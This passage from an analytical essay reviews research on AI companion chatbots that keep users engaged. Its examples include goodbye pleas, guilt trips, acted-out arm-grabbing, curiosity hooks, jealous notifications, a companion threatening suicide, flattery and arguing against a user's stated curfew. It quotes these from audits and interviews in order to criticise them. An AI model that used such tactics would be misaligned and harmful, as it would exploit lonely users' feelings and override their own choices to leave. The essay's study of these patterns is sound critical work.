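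The six attributes fit a chatbot's goodbye plea less well than they fit buttons and boxes. When a chatbot says it will be sad without the user, the interface doesn't change. The plea is deceptive if the user believes it, and asymmetric only in that it makes leaving feel ruder than staying. Much of its force comes from ordinary manners, which the six attributes don't cover.

### When a company cannot avoid choosing

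A company has to give its chatbot some tone and settings, but that alone doesn't justify choosing the ones that people come back to, as defenders of engaging design claim it does. Similarly, passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't justify one of them deliberately bumping a rival off the train.

A company that tests two tones and keeps the one that produces longer sessions is in a similar position. It had to choose a tone, but it could have used a different measure. If a warm tone turned out to help people say what was troubling them and log off sooner, a company that had chosen warmth for the users' sake would keep it, but one that had chosen it to lengthen sessions would not.

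The defence also applies to only two of the five features, the warm tone and memory by default, because only these involve a choice that the company cannot avoid. A company can send no notification instead of "I miss you". A chatbot can be friendly without claiming to need anyone, and it can answer a goodbye with "take care".

Remembering conversations and training models on them are separate choices. Joshi and colleagues point out that ChatGPT saves conversations unless the user deletes them or opens a temporary chat. Chatbots often have a second default that lets the company train its models on what people write. Memory helps the user when, for example, the chatbot remembers Tuesday's job interview, but training on that conversation mainly helps the company, which could leave memory on and ask permission for the training.

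A company can also ask users what tone they want. Replika already lets people choose between a friend and a romantic partner, and any chatbot could ask users on its first screen how warm they want it to be. The wording of the question would influence the answers, so this would not be neutral either, but users would know they had a choice and could make it themselves.

### Six ways to answer a goodbye

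The best evidence on goodbye pleas comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching real conversations for sixty farewell expressions. These appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot for casual talk; 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion; and 11.8% of 2,198 from their own earlier experiment. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest did.

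They then audited six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. An AI model, GPT-4o, played a user making small talk. After it had exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, the researchers sent a goodbye picked at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the companion's reply. They did this 200 times per app, with a new account or conversation each time. The abstract describes these 1,200 goodbyes as "real farewells", although the user was simulated. Two of the researchers read all the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, and their judgements almost always matched.

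The table gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The quotations come from the apps, and the example of an ignored goodbye is an illustration.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
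| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that seem to require an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Acts as though the user needs permission to go | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
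| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | Another question about the film they were discussing | 3% |

Flourish used none of these tactics. Across the other five apps, 37.4% of 1,000 replies used at least one. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that the overall figure was far higher than the team had expected (*‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, 2025).

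The 37% includes some mild remarks, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say to mean only that the evening was pleasant. Replies that claimed emotional harm or acted out physical restraint make up at most 129 in 1,000, which is still a lot for a conversation of four exchanges with a stranger.

Role-play explains part of the result. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which are possessive because their creators wrote them that way. But Replika offers a single supportive companion, and nearly a third of its replies still used a tactic.

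Financial incentives don't neatly explain the rates. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, which rewards longer sessions, yet these three apps had the two highest rates of the five and the lowest. Flourish differs from the rest in several ways. It focuses on mental health, is a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), and sold no premium extras at the time. Its results show that a companion app can let people leave, but we can't tell from them which of these differences was responsible.

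These figures allow only a rough estimate of how often users meet a tactic, because none of the goodbye rates comes from the five apps that used the tactics. The lowest and highest rates in the three sets of conversations suggest that between 115 and 232 of every 1,000 conversations would include a goodbye. If chatbots answered 37.4% of those goodbyes with a tactic, users would meet one in 43 to 87 conversations, or 4% to 9% of the total. The range would be 68 to 137 at PolyBuzz's rate and 16 to 31 at Chai's.

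People who talk longest say goodbye most often, so the app has the most chances to use a tactic to keep them from leaving. A heavy user who has one long conversation a day and says goodbye in half of them would encounter such a tactic about 68 times a year.

### What kept people talking

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,458 US adults in all (their abstract gives 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Everyone then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random. One was neutral and wished the person a peaceful day. The other five each used a tactic from the audit; the researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye. A button for ending the conversation then appeared, and people could press it or keep chatting for up to ten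 minutes. The researchers had not told them that they would earn a small bonus for staying.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. After the neutral reply, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. The most effective tactic was a hook based on fear of missing out, in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing before they went. People who got it sent an average of 3.60 further messages and stayed for 98 seconds.

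The widely quoted 14-fold rise comes from this result. The increase was a little over fourteen times the neutral figure, so the total was nearly sixteen times as high. The ratio is large partly because the neutral figure, 0.23, is so small. In absolute terms, the hook added about three short messages and 82 seconds. Jessie's plea that she needed the user added 26 seconds and less than one message.

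The effect on real users could be larger, because participants had chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes and had no reason to be attached to her. It could also be smaller, because participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to, not because they needed to leave, and people in a paid study may be in less of a hurry than someone at home.

Afterwards participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers tested whether these ratings could explain the extra engagement. Curiosity explained some of the hook's effect. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that people wrote back briefly to object. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement.

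Such tests are weaker than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, which people reported from memory. The second experiment gives firmer evidence about enjoyment. Its 1,160 participants got either the hook or a neutral goodbye. People who got the hook stayed to hear what Jessie had to say, but they did not expect to enjoy it more. Expected enjoyment was about 57 on a 100-point scale in both groups, while curiosity was about 68 with the hook and 51 without it. The hook worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

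A company might reply that curious people who get an answer have got what they wanted. But when a friend mentions one more thing, there usually is one. Jessie's line was scripted, and the thing it hinted at did not exist until the person asked.

Politeness seems to have mattered too. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people wrote back after one of the tactics. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were courteous about it. Among those who got the plea, 54% were courteous, 21% pushed back and only 2% seemed curious. One participant reassured Jessie that she had been "more than enough". Another, whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm, offered to come back after eight.

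That makes the plea look more like pressure than trickery. People can feel rude about leaving Jessie without believing that she is sad. The researchers did not code replies to the neutral goodbye in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the courtesy was due to the tactics. They also warn that guilt may develop only after longer acquaintance, so someone who has talked to the same Replika for two years might feel a lot of it.

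### The tactic that costs the company nothing

If users resent these tactics, companies might drop them without outside pressure. In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how they would respond to it. The table combines their answers with the engagement figures from the first experiment. The last two columns run from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others |
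|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |

Begging users to stay or grabbing them lost a company a lot of goodwill for a small gain in engagement. These tactics also made people more likely to consider the company liable and say it deserved to be sued. The hook produced the most engagement and did no harm on any of these measures, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye.

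The experiment measured reactions to two lines of text, not cancelled subscriptions. The neutral reply was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the milder tactics look better by comparison. Still, the gap between the hook and the plea is too wide for that to explain.

Concern for their reputation would therefore push companies away from the ugliest tactics and towards the one that works best. De Freitas came close to recommending this in the Harvard Gazette, where he urged companies to reconsider the tactics or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". That may be sound business advice, but it would not help a user who wanted to end the conversation.

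Users have some protection if they recognize the manipulation. A 2026 summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate. But an appeal to curiosity is hard to resent, so many people may never suspect it.

De Freitas and colleagues studied only companion apps, so their 37% figure doesn't cover general-purpose assistants, where most daily emotional use takes place. But Joshi and colleagues found ChatGPT ending an ordinary answer with a teaser that offered to reveal something more if the user wanted it. The companion apps used much the same tactic after users said goodbye.

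### Patterns that exploit a relationship

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed sixteen people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, nearly all of them aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories in a diary, with prompts for particular moments such as a bedtime conversation. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. Six people had chosen a general-purpose product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, and the rest had used companion apps.

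Several of the five design features appear in their accounts. When one man told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied by asking whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he asked what was worrying it. A woman who had gone to see her human boyfriend got notifications from her Character.AI companion asking why she was with a person and not with him. Another woman suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but she had also come to feel that he might need company more than she did.

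Some of the behaviour led directly to payment. One participant's AI boyfriend would block her during quarrels, and she had to win him back. The app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day, and quarrels used them up quickly, so she had to pay to make up with him.

In the most alarming case, a Character.AI companion threatened to kill himself when a participant tried to break up with him. He had seemed like a gentleman at first, but another user had based him on a character with a mental illness from a book the participant did not know. The company probably did not write or ask for the threat, but its product let a young woman receive one without any warning about the character. She says the experience left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

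Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests and not their own. Mathur's list lacked this concept. People keep relationships alive by apologising after a quarrel or comforting an anxious partner, and these designs use the same habits to get users to send messages and pay fees.

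The definition still requires somebody to decide what is in the user's interests. One participant, who is autistic, had a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have had similar trouble with its family. The claim was false, and it strengthened the bond. Chen and Hiniker present this as manufactured intimacy, but the participant said that the companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid.

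A study of sixteen people can show that these things happen, but not how often. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships with chatbots, so they may be more involved than most users. Participants chose which chats to share, and the diary asked for memorable moments, so uneventful chats would rarely appear in it. Chen and Hiniker also write that companions are "designed" to retain users, but they saw only what the chatbots wrote. Interviews with users cannot show whether a company planned a jealous message or the model learned it from romance novels.

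*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a shorter workshop paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws on a wider set of material, including the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. Using complete histories avoids the problem of participants picking their own excerpts. The paper names seven patterns, including baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people and soliciting care.

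Hiniker and colleagues also describe how general-purpose assistants often praise a request, answer it and then offer to do more, such as suggesting another way to cook potatoes. Companion chatbots are more direct. When one user mentioned a nine o'clock curfew, the chatbot replied that a few more minutes wouldn't hurt. The authors class both as endless coaxing, but the curfew reply is worse because the chatbot was arguing against a limit the user had just stated. An offer of another recipe is easy to ignore and sometimes useful. The paper gives no counts for any of the seven patterns.

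### Patterns to offer and patterns to avoid

Joshi and colleagues provide the fullest catalogue, listing 37 dark patterns in five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users, prolonging engagement, faking social connection and pushing people to spend. They gathered patterns that other researchers had described on websites, in games and on social media, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. The catalogue therefore shows which patterns are possible, but not how common they are. For instance, they say they have no evidence that companies deliberately target users at vulnerable moments, and nobody has yet seen a chatbot demand payment not to delete a user's stored memories.

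Some of the catalogue's labels are also harsher than the examples under them. "Privacy Zuckering" means getting people to share more than they intended, but one example is ChatGPT and Claude asking for a room's dimensions when someone wanted furniture advice. A good shop assistant would ask the same question. Features in the catalogue therefore deserve a closer look before anyone condemns them.

Joshi and colleagues recognise this, and they distinguish designs that some users may want, given safeguards, from designs that companies should avoid. Playacting belongs to the first group. A companion that talks about the film it "watched" or describes its feelings is pretending, and many people enjoy that. Joshi and colleagues recommend that companies turn on role-play and simulated emotion only for users who ask for them, and likewise for personalisation that goes beyond what the service needs.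 They also mostly accept game-like rewards, such as Replika's rewards for logging in every day, if the purpose is clear and users can turn them off.

An opt-in does much less to address the patterns the researchers want companies to avoid, such as shaming people for leaving, using their attachment to sell them things and passing off advertising as advice. In another example, Meta's chatbot promised not to tell a soul when the researchers said they had a secret to tell it. No setting would make that promise true, because company staff may read conversations.

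The division seems to exist because some features keep their value when the user understands them, while others work only by disadvantaging the user. For example, a person can enjoy the film talk while knowing that it is a game, but a disguised advertisement is of no use to someone who recognizes it as one.

Role-play complicates the division, because a user may choose a clingy character who then pleads with her to stay at bedtime, which the catalogue would otherwise rule out. Chen and Hiniker's advice that companions should accept a user's departure gracefully suggests where the limit could lie. A chatbot playing a vampire may beg the user's character not to leave the castle, but when the user types that she has work in the morning and is closing the app, she has stepped out of the story and the chatbot should say goodnight.

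## What it means to give users what they want

Someone who picks a clingy vampire on Character.AI has chosen the clinginess, so the company can fairly say that it gave her what she asked for. Defenders of companion apps can make a similar case for the products as a whole:

1. Adults who return to a product every day show that they value it.
2. A company that supplies what people value, without force or fraud, respects them.
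3. So a company that encourages people to return is doing them a service.

There is a strong case that chatbots are giving emotionally reliant users what they want. Anyone can delete a chatbot in a few seconds, and a person who has opened one on three hundred evenings could have done something else each time. Users also know things that their critics do not, such as what those evenings were like before. Overruling them would mean deciding how lonely adults may spend their time, which many people would find paternalistic. Encouraging users to return can also be welcome or helpful. A gym that texts a member who has stopped coming may well be doing him a favour, and most people are glad of a friend who writes first.

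Many users describe their chatbots in a way that fits the argument. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts on a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their AI partners. Many members had not been looking for a partner, and the relationship grew out of ordinary use. The benefits they mentioned most were less loneliness, support at any hour and better mental health. Some admitted to emotional dependence, but few reported harm. The sample favours happy stories, though, because members of a supportive forum had voted these posts to the top.

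In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) report more mixed results from a survey of 467 American and British adults who talk to AI for social purposes. They sorted respondents into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. The closer the bond, the more cared for and connected people felt, but closeness was only weakly related to general loneliness. People could be very close to an AI without believing that it had a mind. This supports the defenders, because it suggests that a strong attachment need not rest on a false belief.

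### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best evidence that people value a particular chatbot's manner is how users reacted when a company took one away. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Within hours people were protesting on X under the hashtag #Keep4o.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. One user had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said the model had been a partner in their creative business. People also objected to having no say. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed",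 about half demanded rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of the others. These posts were not clearly more likely to express grief, so the protest seems to have combined two complaints, about losing a companion and about how the company had behaved.

OpenAI gave in within days and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The company says this feedback shaped its later models and that it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. At first glance, OpenAI was responding to user demand.

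The restoration of GPT-4o did not last. In late September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people trying to recreate the model before the deadline. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' programs to its models, but *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

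Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o (a post could give two), 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Supporters were still campaigning in October 2026, after the model's retirement, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going"). One supporter, who compared his request to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe, proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,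 so that people could run it themselves.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That may still be many people, since 0.1% of every hundred million users is 100,000. The share also understates demand, because free users could not choose the model.

Even so, the figure is a problem for the first premise of the responsiveness argument. For 451 days a huge number of people came back to GPT-4o, which by that premise showed that they valued it. But most of them used the new model once OpenAI made it the default. Some could not afford the old one and others may have found the new one better, but many had presumably been using ChatGPT without caring which model answered. Their daily visits were evidence that they valued the service, but only weak evidence that they valued any one feature of it. The protesters gave much better evidence, because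 they said what they wanted and went to some trouble to get it.

The protest can also be read less favorably. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, and who saw the attachment itself as a safety concern. The posts alone are not enough to tell whether this is right, because people would beg to have the model back whether they had found something good or had become dependent on it.

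### Choices and considered preferences

A revealed preference is what economists call the preference that a person's choices suggest. Choices are useful evidence because people can easily say they want something without acting on it. Plenty of people say they want to read more poetry, for example, and then spend their evenings doing other things. But a choice shows only what someone preferred at that moment, among the options they were aware of and given what they believed.

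A user might tell her chatbot that she is going to bed, then decide about a minute later to stay after it responds with a plea. Both choices reveal a preference, but the company's engagement figures will mainly reflect the second, because it adds minutes to the session.

To decide which choice matters more, we need some idea of her considered preference, meaning what she would want on informed reflection. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on free will gives the best-known account of how a person can be divided in this way. It distinguishes first-order desires, such as the desire for a drink, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One hates the craving and wants his desire to abstain to win, while the other is content with his addiction. Only the unwilling addict is acting on a desire that he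 does not want to be moved by.

Imagine two men who open a companion app at ten every night. One looks forward to it all day and is glad of it afterwards. The other has deleted the app four times and reinstalled it within a week each time. The company's records of a typical evening would look the same for both. The argument that the app is responding to user demand works for the first man, but the second man's daily return shows only that his desire to talk is stronger than his desire to stop.

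Frankfurt's distinction also explains why the nine o'clock check-in is easy to defend. The woman who set it up wants to drink and also wants to drink less, and she has told the assistant which desire she wants to act on.

But second-order desires are not always wiser than first-order ones. A shy man may wish he did not enjoy talking to a chatbot only because his brother would laugh at him. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, and asked why they should have any special authority. Requiring reflection to be informed helps a little, since the man might stop minding his brother's opinion if he thought about it. But people who reflect properly may still want to keep their chatbot. Many of the #Keep4o protesters had reflected at length and wanted GPT-4o more than ever.

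Defenders can repair their first premise by limiting it to adults who return every day and would approve of their own habit. That makes the argument much better, but a company could no longer support it by citing its engagement figures.

### Learned wants and manufactured wants

A person might also endorse a desire that the company itself created. Economists debated this about consumer goods long before chatbots. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, claimed that as a society grows richer, the process that satisfies people's wants increasingly creates them too, passively when people see what their neighbours have bought and actively through advertising. Wants from other sources did not trouble him. If demons gave a man a sudden passion for silk shirts or chamber pots every morning, finding him the goods would be worthwhile. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and they grew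 more demanding each time he satisfied them, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

Galbraith concluded that satisfying wants cannot justify production if production creates those wants. He compared economists who defended production this way to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to fill them. As a rough test, he proposed that a want cannot be very urgent if sellers have to persuade people to have it, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food.

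Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that people do learn nearly all their wants beyond food, shelter and sex from the society around them, but that this does not make those wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen was not "original" with him. If a want were unimportant because production created it, literature, music and painting would be worth very little. Schools try to give children a taste for poetry, and few people object.

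Hayek's reply refutes the simple complaint that users did not want an AI companion until companies sold them one. But he conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought this was impossible because every producer competes with many others, and other people's example influences consumers far more than producers do.

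A chatbot company is closer to Hayek's exception than a soap manufacturer was in 1961. Its product talks to each customer alone, often about private matters, and adapts to what they say. The company can also keep whichever messages bring the most people back. Other people's example may influence users less, since someone talking to a companion at midnight usually has nobody nearby to discuss it with. Still, the company doesn't control its users. They can leave or easily switch to a rival product, and most people who try a chatbot do not fall in love with it.

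Loneliness also complicates Galbraith's test. A lonely person, like a hungry one, does not need an advertisement to want companionship. But a chatbot company may have created a narrower want, such as the urge to find out what the chatbot was about to say when the user logged off. The user's existing want for companionship does not justify cultivating that urge.

Philosophers later debated whether this kind of persuasion takes away people's autonomy. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising seldom does. He counted a desire as autonomous if the person accepts it on reflection, and he thought that people accept most of the desires that advertising gives them. As evidence, he mentioned that he often bought the same product again without regret. Roger Crisp answered in 1987 that people may accept a desire only because they do not know how they came to have it. Most people have a second-order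 desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge, so they might reject the first desire if they learned its history.

Arrington's evidence is close to the first premise of the responsiveness argument, but importantly adds "without regret". Crisp's reply suggests asking people again once they know how the product works on them, but it does not show that advertising usually fails this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate advertisers' power over consumers.

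Neither Galbraith nor Hayek explained how to tell a taste that enriches someone's life from a want that merely keeps a product in use. The two may change differently over time. People who learn to read Austen usually enjoy her more as they go on. A growing need for something people enjoy less and less would look more like Galbraith's demons.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

Psychologists who study addiction separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in gamblers and drug users, wanting may increase as liking decreases. Kirk and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether a relationship-seeking chatbot can produce a mild version of this split in ordinary people.

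They needed a chatbot whose warmth they could turn up and down, so they used a technique called a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms these lists in many successive layers before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own partway through:

new internal state = old internal state + λ × steering vector

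The researchers trained their vector on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. Adding the vector made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made avoidant ones more likely. A multiplier, λ (lambda), set how strongly the vector was applied. They made five versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at λ = 0.28.

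An instruction could have made the model friendly or formal, but then a participant could have told it to stop. In tests with simulated users who asked for a different style, models that relied on such instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the model steered with a vector hardly changed. Steering the model to be warmer also made it flatter people more, so participants who liked the warm chatbot may have been responding partly to flattery.

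The main experiment began with 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five versions, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

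After each conversation, people rated the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. The version they liked most was only moderately relationship-seeking, at 0.5.

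Signs of attachment moved in the opposite direction. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers called separation distress. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. Distress rose over the month in every condition, but more steeply with those versions, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood by it.

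At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. A single session had no such effect. The researchers also told participants that the servers were about to shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time and earned them nothing. In the four-week group, 44% did. Their odds were about twice those of people who had only one session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

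None of this came with better psychological health. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, and found no discernible difference between people who used warm and cold versions. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but that effect also faded. Those who discussed their feelings ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who debated policy. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the conversations probably did not harm them and may just have been a less useful way to spend the time than debating policy.

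Giving the chatbot a memory made people see it as slightly more of a friend, but had no effect on their health or on how much they liked it. Participants noticed when the chatbot remembered them, but even those whose chatbot remembered nothing felt that the warm versions knew them better. If the same is true of commercial products, the warm tone matters more than the memory that usually comes with it.

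### People who want it more and like it less

Averages can hide very different individual experiences, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. They used ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was for liking, and separation distress for wanting. This gave four profiles:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
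| **Liking rose** | 45.2%: growing engagement | 13.8%: satisfied without wanting more |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0%: signs of dependency | 18.1%: losing interest |

The largest group fits the responsiveness argument well, since they liked the chatbot more as time went on and were sorrier to stop. But nearly a quarter of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A company that took growing attachment as proof of satisfaction would be wrong about these people.

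The 23.0% is not the share of people whom a warm chatbot made dependent. It covers everyone in the experiment, including people who had spent the month arguing about government policy with a cold one. To isolate the effect of warmth, Kirk and colleagues used a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm. This is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected, and it comes from a simple formula:

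number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Warm versions produced about 4.3 more cases of the dependency profile per 100 people than cold ones, or one extra case for every 23 people. The published odds ratio implies that the share of people with the profile rose from roughly 21% to 25%. Emotional topics also produced one extra case for every 23 people compared with policy debates. The combination of a warm version and emotional topics is closest to how people use companion apps. It produced one extra case for every 11 people compared with having neither. That is about 9 extra cases per 100 people, or a rise from roughly 18% to 27%.

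If millions of people use such products, 9 in 100 is a lot of people. But the word "harm" in the measure's name is misleading, because nobody diagnosed the participants with anything. The researchers classified people only by whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose liking fell very slightly and whose sadness rose very slightly counted as showing signs of dependency. They also tested only for an increase in risk, which makes a positive result easier to get.

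The weakest part of the evidence is the measure of wanting, a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. People feel sad at the end of a holiday without craving another, and partners in a good marriage may come to miss each other more even as the excitement fades. Kirk and colleagues raise the comparison with human relationships, but answer that people in a deepening relationship should feel better understood, and these participants felt less understood.

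The researchers also paid people to take part and decided when and how long they would talk, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would come back against their better judgement. People who choose a companion app may get more out of it than people assigned to one, or they may be lonelier and more at risk. The effects on liking and attachment were mostly between 4 and 11 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment lasted four weeks, while some people use Replika for years.

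The phrase "addiction-like patterns", used in the summary of Gausen's (2025) talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, is therefore too strong. Larger doses of most addictive substances make dependence worse, whereas the warmest chatbot put people off. Defenders of warm chatbots can also point out that people still found the warm versions more engaging on the last day, though only by 4 points.

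Even on a cautious reading, the experiment weakens the first premise. Liking and wanting diverged in a substantial minority of ordinary adults within a month, so a growing wish to return is not reliable evidence that people are benefiting more from a product. The experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of measuring demand after a single conversation. A company that compared the warm and cold versions that way would have overestimated the lasting difference in appeal almost threefold.

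### How a company could test demand

The other steps of the responsiveness argument also have gaps. A guilt trip can wrong a customer without force or fraud. People who value a product do not necessarily value the company's efforts to bring them back to it. GPT-4o's supporters wanted its companionship, its style and the right to choose it, but nothing in Wu's list of their reasons suggests that they wanted a chatbot to object when they logged off. A company that claims to meet demand should be able to show demand for the particular feature, which it could test in several ways.

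One test of whether users want a feature is whether they would switch it on themselves. Low use of a setting buried in a menu is weak evidence that they wouldn't, so the company would have to ask for a yes or no when someone signs up. Hayek's point about literature is a fair objection to this test, since people cannot always tell in advance what they will come to enjoy. The company could meet that objection by offering a two-week trial, after which the feature would turn off unless the user asked to keep it.

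Crisp's test is whether users would keep a feature once someone explained it to them. The explanation would have to include the feature's purpose as well as its function, for example, "We send this notification because people who receive it open the app more often." Many users might keep a warm tone after reading an honest account of why the company chose it, but fewer would probably keep the notification.

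Kirk and colleagues' results suggest asking users whether they still approve of the chatbot after a month and twenty conversations, rather than after only one. Asking at midday would also be better than asking during a late-night chat, when the wish to continue is strongest.

One way to judge whether a chatbot gives users what they want is to check whether it helps them keep to their own plans. A company could ask new users how much time they would like to spend with the chatbot, then compare their answers with their actual use. If a feature regularly pushes people past the limit they set, the company is satisfying one of their preferences at the expense of one they had thought about more carefully.

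No single answer would be decisive. Someone like Frankfurt's contented addict would pass all of these tests, so the tests can show that a demand is real but not that meeting it is good for the person. People may also set themselves a twenty-minute limit and later reasonably decide that an hour is better.

The tests separate features that engagement figures lump together. The nine o'clock check-in passes the first test because the woman arranged it herself, and GPT-4o passes because subscribers went on selecting it after it stopped being the default. To test the goodbye plea the same way, a company would have to offer a setting that tells the chatbot to try to make users feel bad when they say they are going to bed. A few people might turn that on for role-play, but probably not many others would.

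## Manipulation without a manipulator's intent

A chatbot can learn to plead with users to stay at bedtime because of choices the company made for other reasons, even if nobody wrote the plea or told the model to make it. The company may then truthfully say that it never designed the chatbot to make users feel bad. That sounds like a defence because people usually think of manipulation as intentional.

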